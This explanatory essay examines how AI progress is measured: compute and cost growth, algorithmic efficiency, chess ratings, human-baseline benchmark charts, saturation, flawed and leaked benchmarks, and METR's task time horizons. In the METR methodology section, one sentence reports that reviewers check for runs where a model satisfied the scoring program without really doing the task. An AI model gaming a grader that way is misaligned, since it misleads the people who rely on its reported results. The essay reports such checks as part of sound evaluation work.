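Sevilla and several of his co-authors later founded Epoch AI, whose database now covers more than 3,700 models. According to its recent estimates, resources are growing at very different speeds.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5 | 6.6 months |
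| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Computing power bought per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49 | 1.7 years |
| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4 | about 2 years |

The 90% interval for the growth factor of training compute is 4 to 6. The growth factors for cost (3.5) and computing power per dollar (1.49) multiply to about 5.2, close to the growth in compute. On these figures, most of the increase comes from companies spending more, and a smaller part from getting more computing power per dollar.

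The estimate comes from fitting a line through many models, which is a better way to measure a trend than comparing two famous ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra used about 3,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI released a little over six years earlier. That is a factor of only 3.6 a year, largely because GPT-3 was exceptionally large for 2020.

Estimates of cost vary more than estimates of compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that costs grew about 3.2-fold a year between 2009 and 2022, but warned that the individual costs could be off by several times. A later Epoch AI estimate, covering 45 frontier models, found growth of 2.4-fold a year. It counted the energy for the final training run plus a share of the purchase price of the chips. Over five years, 2.4-fold annual growth multiplies costs by 80, while the latest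 figure of 3.5-fold multiplies them by 525, so a forecast of training budgets depends heavily on which estimate it uses.

A company spends more on compute in total than on any one training run, since it also pays for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

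Growth figures for chips can refer to the chips sold in a period or to all the chips in existence. The 2.5-fold rate in the table is for sales, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* tracks the total stock, which had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. After a surge in sales, the stock can keep growing quickly even while sales growth slows, because each new batch is still large relative to the existing stock. Quoting the 3.3-fold rate one month and the 2.5-fold rate the next would therefore look like a slowdown even if neither rate had changed.

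Growth in the capacity of the same stock of chips depends on the work being measured. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the number of 8-bit operations the world's AI chips can perform grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Running a large model involves moving a lot of data in and out of memory, so a new chip can be much better at this work than its arithmetic speed suggests.

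Growth in the world's stock of AI chips also limits how long frontier training runs can keep growing at their current rate. Since runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, the hardware behind a frontier run must have grown by about 5/1.4, or 3.6-fold, a year. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the share used by a single run rises by nearly 40% a year. This can continue for some time because most of the world's AI chips probably don't belong to frontier labs, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. Once the top companies control a much larger share of the chips, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make more. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

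Training runs may reach their maximum length sooner. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and projects that frontier models will reach that point around 2027. A company that waits can use better chips and methods to overtake one that started earlier. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips, but they would then reach the limit on supply sooner.

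While training has become more expensive, the price of using a model of any given ability has fallen. Epoch AI finds that it drops between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score a model has to match. That range is too wide to summarize in a single figure. These are also prices, which can fall because competition cuts profits as well as because computation gets cheaper. And a lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, because a reasoning model may write many more tokens before it answers.

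### Doing the same with less compute

Researchers also find ways to get the same result with fewer operations, through better network designs, training procedures or data. To measure this algorithmic efficiency, they choose a result and track how the minimum compute needed to achieve it falls over time.

OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* measured the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. For the higher accuracy of a later network, ResNet-50, the doubling time was 17 months. Efficiency rose faster in translation and Go. The transformer beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute, a doubling every six months. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the compute, a doubling every four months. These two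 comparisons cover short periods that begin or end with a celebrated breakthrough, so they probably overstate the normal pace.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Forecasters sometimes multiply such a gain by the growth in physical compute to get the growth in "effective compute", which would be about 14-fold a year.

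That multiplication assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues challenged this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, removed important innovations one at a time from small models, and measured the loss in efficiency. These experiments, together with other published results, accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest appeared only at large scale, mainly because the transformer makes better use of additional compute than the networks it replaced.

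Suppose, for example, that an old method needs C^1.1 operations to match what a new one achieves with C. The new method then reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^0.1, which is about 32 when C is 10¹⁵ and about 316 when C is 10²⁵. A company that scaled up its models over that range would see its measured efficiency advantage grow tenfold without any further inventions. Some of the recorded progress in algorithms may therefore come from growth in compute, which is already counted separately. A university training small models would also have gained much less from the past decade's inventions than the headline rate implies.

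The gains at the frontier are still real, since frontier models operate at large scale. But an estimate made for one model size can be far off for another, so an efficiency rate needs to be given with the model size as well as the result.

### Resources and ability

Data on inputs can show how many operations, chips and dollars go into AI, and how quickly those amounts are rising. Any claim about capability has to be inferred from these data. Charts that compare computers with brains, and news reports that describe compute as "power", use labels that already assume a link between compute and capability.

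There are good grounds for expecting compute and capability to rise together. Larger training runs have led to better models fairly consistently, and for models built in the same way researchers can often predict the improvement. Predicting how much better such a model will be at a particular task is harder. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a task has 20 steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that every tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of a mistake at each step. A model that starts with a 40% chance of error per step would improve as follows:

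| Compute | Chance of error per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 1.25% | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 88% |

Each tenfold increase in compute has the same effect on the error rate, but the first looks like a waste of money and the third or fourth looks like a breakthrough. By the last row the gains are shrinking again. Scores on a test made up of such tasks would follow an S-curve as compute increased steadily, and Epoch AI fits an S-curve when it relates benchmark scores to compute.

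Some important advances used little compute. OpenAI estimated that training the original 2017 transformer took about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 900 times fewer than another translation system in its main chart. It listed the transformer in an appendix of notable results that used modest amounts of compute. The transformer turned out to matter more than anything on the chart, but a series restricted to the largest training runs would have left it out.

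How a company uses its compute also matters. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 but, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, used less compute in its final training run. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, where models learn to reason, and had not yet worked out how to use a very large amount of compute there. A graph of training compute would therefore show a decline from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The usual figures leave out the compute used for experiments. Including it would probably reverse the order, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

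Epoch AI's own estimates contain the same mismatch on a larger scale. Progress on its capability index more than doubled in speed, from 6 points a year for models without reasoning training to 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But Epoch AI describes the growth of frontier training compute since 2020 with a single steady rate of fivefold a year.

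## Test scores over time, set against human performance

Chess has one of the longest regular records of AI performance. From 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played chess programs against one another and published their Elo ratings. In the Elo system, the gap between two ratings predicts results. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

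points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only differences between ratings have meaning, as with Epoch AI's capability index.

The best program's rating rose from 1,631 to 3,586 over those years, or about 50 points a year. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, progress was very regular except in 2008, when the top rating jumped about four years ahead of the trend. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead that year, but the SSDF also began testing on a faster computer. The average program gained 120 points, so the faster computer probably explains about that much of the top rating's 303-point jump.

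Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* adds human reference lines to this record, at 800 for a novice, 1,700 for an intermediate player, 2,300 for an expert and 2,882 for the highest-rated human ever. The best program was already above the intermediate line in 1985, and it passed the expert line in 1995 and the line for the highest-rated human in 2006. The date when computers overtook humans can therefore differ by more than twenty years, depending on which human level is used.

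AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. The end of that period is much better documented than the beginning, which relies on a book that rates a 1957 program at 800 without citing a source. The period ends in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but a player can win a six-game match without being stronger overall. Deep Blue also ran on special chips, while the SSDF (Swedish Chess Computer Association) tested programs on ordinary computers.

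Now that no human can compete with chess programs, the programs get their ratings only from playing each other. Pohl (2026), who tests the program Stockfish, rated its best version at 3,920 in December 2026 but calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings for programs no longer exist. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another. The two lists use different opponents and different sets of shuffled starting positions. Still, Elo ratings have no maximum, whereas scores on most AI tests stop at 100%, so the chess record continues to show improvement long after programs passed the human level.

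### Putting different tests on one scale

Researchers turn a benchmark into a trend line by plotting each published result by date and keeping only those that beat every earlier one. Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024), for example, tracks the share of photographs for which a model's most confident label is correct. A line of records can never fall, so a lucky result remains the record until a higher score beats it. Suppose 20 systems each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly and take a 500-question test. If their errors are independent, the best of them will typically score about 83%, and the line will show about three points of progress even though the systems are equally able.

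In 2021 Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew several such lines on one chart by giving every test the same starting height and the same human level. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* added newer language tests in 2023, and Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) adapted the result for a general audience. Its version has twelve tests and data from 1998 to 2023. The first AI score on each test is at −100 and human performance is at 0, so the height of any later score is

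y = 100 × (score − human) / (human − first score).

Contextual AI's formula divides by the absolute difference between the starting score and the human score, which equals the human score minus the starting score as long as people outscore the first system. Our World in Data's scale is 100 times larger. If a test counts errors, as speech recognition tests usually do, the errors have to be converted to accuracy first, or the starting point would be +100.

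Here are two invented tests on which AI now scores 85.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| First AI score | 60 | 5 |
| Human score | 90 | 95 |
| AI score now | 85 | 85 |
| Points behind people | 5 | 10 |
| Height on the chart | −16.7 | −11.1 |
| Height of a perfect score | +33.3 | +5.6 |

On test A the height is 100 × (85 − 90)/(90 − 60) = −16.7, and on test B it is 100 × (85 − 95)/(95 − 5) = −11.1. AI is 10 points behind people on test B and only 5 behind on test A, yet its line is closer to the human level on test B because the chart plots the share of the original gap that remains, and test B began with a much larger gap. The last row matters for claims that AI is "far above" humans, because even a perfect score on test B would be only 5.6 units above the human level on the chart.

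Contextual AI took each benchmark's starting score from the best result in the paper that introduced it, so the score depends on which systems that paper tested. If the creators of test A had included a stronger system that scored 80, today's 85 would sit at −50 instead of −16.7, even though the current AI and human scores would be the same. The starting point also affects how fast progress appears. The lines for handwriting and speech recognition, which begin early, take more than a decade to approach the human level, while some later ones take only a few years. Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) cautions that this is partly because of when researchers began testing. If they had started testing language understanding much earlier, its progress would look much slower.

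Equal steps on the chart are not equally hard either. On test A, going from 60 to 65 and going from 85 to 90 both raise the line by 16.7 units, but the first removes an eighth of the remaining errors and the second removes a third. The questions left at the end are also usually the hardest or flawed ones.

### The people behind the zero line

Many benchmarks have no human score, and those that have one often give few details about it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people taking the test.

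Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined whose scores were used as the human baseline in well-known tests of natural language understanding (NLU). In one of these, SuperGLUE, the best systems had beaten people on six of ten tasks. The systems answered every test question, but on most tasks the people answered a random sample of 100. For BoolQ, a task with yes-or-no questions about short passages, that was 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% on BoolQ, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, a 95% confidence interval around the human score runs from about 83% to 95%, so the system's apparent lead is well within the uncertainty.

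Pay varied from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and researchers combined people's answers in different ways. On most SuperGLUE tasks the human score came from a majority vote, usually of five workers, but on one it was the average of individual scores. The choice of method can make a large difference. If five people each have an 80% chance of answering correctly, and their mistakes are independent, their average score is 80% but their majority vote is right 94% of the time. An AI system scoring 87% would beat their average but not their majority vote.

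*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which AI systems are compared with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and use the same instructions and tools. This would make baselines more comparable, but for a test of medicine or programming, a comparison with people who do that work may be more useful. Ideally a benchmark would report scores for several groups, but the data often do not allow it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) could not divide the 189 people who took one reliability test into groups, because the published data had no information about individuals.

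### When the top scores bunch together

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Kiela and colleagues note that GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, saturated within a year, although its creators thought the methods of the time could not solve it. The best ImageNet accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*.

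In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best systems divided by the uncertainty of that gap. An index near 1 means that the top five systems are practically tied. They found that 29 of the benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation.

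The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty. To keep very large tests from dominating, they calculate it as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. Take a test of 10,000 questions on which the best system scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. Treated as 100 questions, it has a saturation index of 0.78 and counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the real sizes, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking changed little. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so five systems tied at 30% would count as saturated too. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the count of saturated ones.

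Among the 60 benchmarks studied, those with private questions were about as saturated as public ones. But only four were private, which is too few to show that keeping questions private doesn't slow saturation.

If the test was sound, saturation may mean that AI has mastered the task. But a flat line after that point is not evidence that AI has stopped improving, because the test can no longer measure improvement.

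### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

Scores can also level off below 100% because the official answers to some questions are wrong or disputed. Declerck and colleagues found a BoolQ item that asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is yes. A person who reads the passage carefully loses a point, while an AI system can still gain it by picking up patterns in the training questions that happen to match the answer key. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) compared people's judgements with the single official answers in several common benchmarks and found high levels of disagreement. Errors in the answer key lower the human line as well as the scores of AI systems.

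The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard test of AI programming for about a year and a half. It has 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code as it was before developers fixed it, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed flawed ones.

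Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. One hidden test, for instance, required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 82, or 16%, of the benchmark's problems, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. Flaws in the test therefore caused at least part of the slowdown below that level.

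Leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, and Google's could do so from a problem's identification number alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it stopped reporting them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests people use, but it reported contamination in its own models too, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

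OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. Scores on its public problems had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated, from a second audit, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so at least about ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests so loose that incomplete fixes could pass. Progress could therefore have been slower or faster than it appeared on the graph.

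### Choosing which tests to plot

A chart can also mislead through the tests it leaves out. In 2023, when most lines on the human-baseline chart were near or above zero, Declerck and colleagues pointed to MathQA, a set of math word problems on which people scored 87% and the best system 54.2%. On XTREME, which covers dozens of languages, people were still 8 points ahead. The chart's twelve tests included neither of these, nor the set of questions that Kiela and colleagues describe as written specifically to fool AI models. Systems that scored over 90% on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another stayed below 50% on the harder rounds of this last set.

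The omissions can also make progress look slower. Stanford's annual AI Index analysed about 50 benchmarks one year and published just over 20, dropping some because their scores had barely changed, in many cases because the benchmarks were saturated. Our World in Data's data for the human-baseline chart end in 2023, so the chart also omits newer systems' results.

Our World in Data labels the GLUE line "Language understanding" and the line for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles, "Complex reasoning". These labels are easier to read than the benchmarks' own names, but they make a result on one test sound like a result about a whole ability. In the accompanying article, Our World in Data does warn that AI systems can fail in surprising ways outside these tests.

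Despite all this, the charts are valuable. Benchmark scores are public, other researchers can usually repeat the tests, and together the records cover decades. Rescaling can stretch or squash a line, and a different human baseline can change the date when AI appears to pass human performance, but neither can change which of two AI systems scored higher on the same test. When a newer system answers far more of the same questions correctly, leaked questions can explain some of the improvement, but they don't explain well why scores have risen similarly on many tests by different creators, going back to the handwritten digits of the 1990s. Outsiders can also find errors more easily when questions are public, as Declerck and colleagues did with the shower gel question. Each test is useful for only a short time, which is one reason researchers now combine many of them into an index.

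### Average scores and reliability

Even on a sound test with a good human baseline, the score is usually an average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

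Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, kept an original question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain, require no expertise, and make an AI failure look absurd. Four people then answered each one without a calculator, web search or AI, and Kelly and colleagues discarded any that fewer than three of the four people got right. On the remaining 136 questions, people were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute.

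Eighteen models, most of them newer than those used to select the questions, then answered every question six times. Twelve had a higher average score than the people. Kelly and colleagues used the six attempts to estimate how often a model would get 16 out of 16 on a family of four questions, each asked four times. The table compares this estimate with the rate expected from the model's average score if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

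| Model | Average score | 16 out of 16, if mistakes were independent | 16 out of 16, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The models' failures cluster on particular questions, which makes them more reliable than they would be if their mistakes were independent. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored above the human average, failed at least once in more than a third of the families. It trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the average score and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. Such failures matter to anyone who wants to run a model thousands of times without checking each result, though even a correct test answer may not amount to usable work.

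An average can also hide differences in the kinds of task that people and models get wrong. On the 315 original questions, before the final selection, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76%, and best on visual ones, at 84%. The models did the reverse on the final set, scoring 98% on the mathematical tasks and 83% on the visual ones. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning time did little to fix them. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its 16-out-of-16 rate rose by 42.4 points on mathematical tasks but only 3.1 points on visual ones.

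Kelly and colleagues selected questions that AI models had gotten wrong, so the failure rates do not apply to easy questions in general. The exam also can't show that people are more reliable than AI, because each person answered an original question only once and nobody answered the variants. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 original questions, or 63%, while the best twelve models answered between 88% and 98% of individual questions correctly on all four attempts. These figures are not directly comparable, because four people answering once is different from one person answering four times, but they don't support treating the human line as flawless performance.

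## Time horizons: task difficulty measured in human working time

METR designed the time horizon to measure task difficulty in a unit anyone can picture, the time a skilled person would need for the same work. A benchmark score, by contrast, cannot rise above 100% and does not by itself show how hard the questions are. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, observed that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. Consistent with this, models from early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours.

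### From tasks to a horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as looking up a fact, writing a function or training a classifier. Each task comes with self-contained instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says a task must also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

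METR then hires professionals in these fields, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a 2026 paper by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

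Next, METR connects the model to tools and uses a small practice set to find a set-up that suits it. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times on its own, within a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which the model satisfied the scoring program without really doing the task.

The fourth step turns these successes and failures into a curve. If p is the chance that the model completes a task and t is the human time in minutes, METR fits

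log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t).

The logarithm on the left is natural, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model. The slope β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer, since each doubling of t multiplies the odds by e^(−β). METR estimates α and β separately for each model. Because some tasks are closely related, it gives less weight to those in large families.

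The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve gives p = 0.5. METR's January 2026 figure for GPT-5 was 214 minutes. Suppose that the slope is 0.6. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so

α = 0.6 × log₂(214) = 0.6 × 7.74 ≈ 4.64.

For an 80% chance of success the odds are 4, and their natural logarithm is 1.386. Therefore

log₂(t) = (4.64 − 1.386)/0.6 ≈ 5.43, and t ≈ 2^5.43 ≈ 43 minutes.

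The same curve gives a chance of success for any length of task.

| Human time | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 43 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 75% |
| 3 hours 34 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 21% |

The 50% and 80% horizons both come from one fitted curve with two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. Suppose a newer model does better on long tasks and equally well on short ones. The curve becomes flatter, perhaps with a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.5. The 80% horizon then drops from 43 minutes to 35, although the model has not become worse at anything. One of the main developers of the method at METR acknowledges this effect and describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought.

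The formula would also give this example a 99% horizon of about one minute, but METR does not publish such figures. The developer estimates that measuring them would require around 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The line's slope gives the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the earlier steps do not force the horizons to grow exponentially.

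### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are a person's working time, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they need to look up less.

A model with a two-hour time horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances depend largely on the particular task. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task therefore often won't help.

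A horizon also should not be read as a share of someone's job. The people METR timed came to each task with little or no background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours than to two hours of work by someone who knows the project. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. A 50% chance of success is of little use when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. The developer at METR suggests that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

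Doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. Even if a model needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each one will take a person longer to fix. To estimate hours saved from a time horizon, researchers would need to record how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves.

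The unit becomes vague for very long tasks. METR's version 1.1 tasks are self-contained, but projects that take months usually involve collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can complete a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or with no feedback at all. The tasks METR had by the end of 2025 could not be used to determine which, because none of them involved a conversation with a person.

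In follow-up work, METR found broadly similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' visual perception was poor. The developer puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes.

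### Versions 1.0 and 1.1

In its original 2025 analysis, METR used 170 tasks and found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR replaced it with version 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The table includes the models that METR had added to version 1.0 by then, with uncertainty intervals in brackets where METR gave them.

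| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Models | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR left out models that were no longer available, needed too much adaptation or had been far behind the leading models. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the trend since 2019 is based only partly on new measurements.

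The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from about 5.4 months to 4.3 because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. This increased the number of doublings between the two models, which were released just over 32 months apart, from 5.7 to 6.5. The estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

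METR had also moved to different software for running the tests. To separate the effects of the two changes, it tested five models on the old tasks using both systems. All five horizons stayed within their earlier intervals, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old system. The change in tasks therefore explains most of the difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different trends.

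The new doubling time since 2023 lies just inside the old interval. This is only limited reassurance, because the old interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and version 1.1 kept most of the old tasks.

The growth rate depends even more on the trend line's starting date than on the version. Under version 1.1, horizons grew about 3.6-fold a year if the line starts in 2019, 7-fold if it starts in 2023 and 17-fold if it starts in 2024. Any of these could appear in a headline as METR's growth rate.

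### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's 50% horizon well, METR needs many tasks that the model fails and many that it completes. By January 2026, it had few tasks that the newest models could not do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she had joined METR, Cotra (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but says she does not take the 12 hours literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

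A simplified calculation shows how much chance can affect a horizon measured on only a few long tasks. Suppose that 31 tasks, the number of long ones in version 1.1, each take people 16 hours, and that a model has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each, so its true horizon is 16 hours. By luck alone, its measured success rate could easily fall between 32% and 68%. With a slope of 0.6, those rates correspond to horizons of about 7 and 37 hours. The real tasks varied widely in length, so even fewer than 31 were close to 16 hours.

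Once a model completes most of the longest tasks in a test set, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time is longer than any task in the set. The estimate of that length then depends on how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks in the set get longer, and assumes that it keeps falling at the same rate beyond them. A few faulty tasks can also change the estimate substantially, because they account for much of the model's remaining failures.

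Human completion times were also least certain for the long tasks. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the other 26.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next set of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

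The update looks more like a continuation of the recent pace than a change in it. A doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than version 1.1's figure of 4.3 months since 2023, longer than its figure of 2.9 months since 2024, and the same as version 1.0's figure since 2024. Comparing two models gives a similar rate. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If GPT-6 Astra reached a working week, or about 40 hours, in September, the horizon doubled 1.7 times in seven months, or about once every four months. However, the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, and both are imprecise.

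METR also tested models on two tasks that depend on judgement, where no program can check the answer. The models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use and scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. The scoring task may be the one that METR (2026) had used in September, with a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

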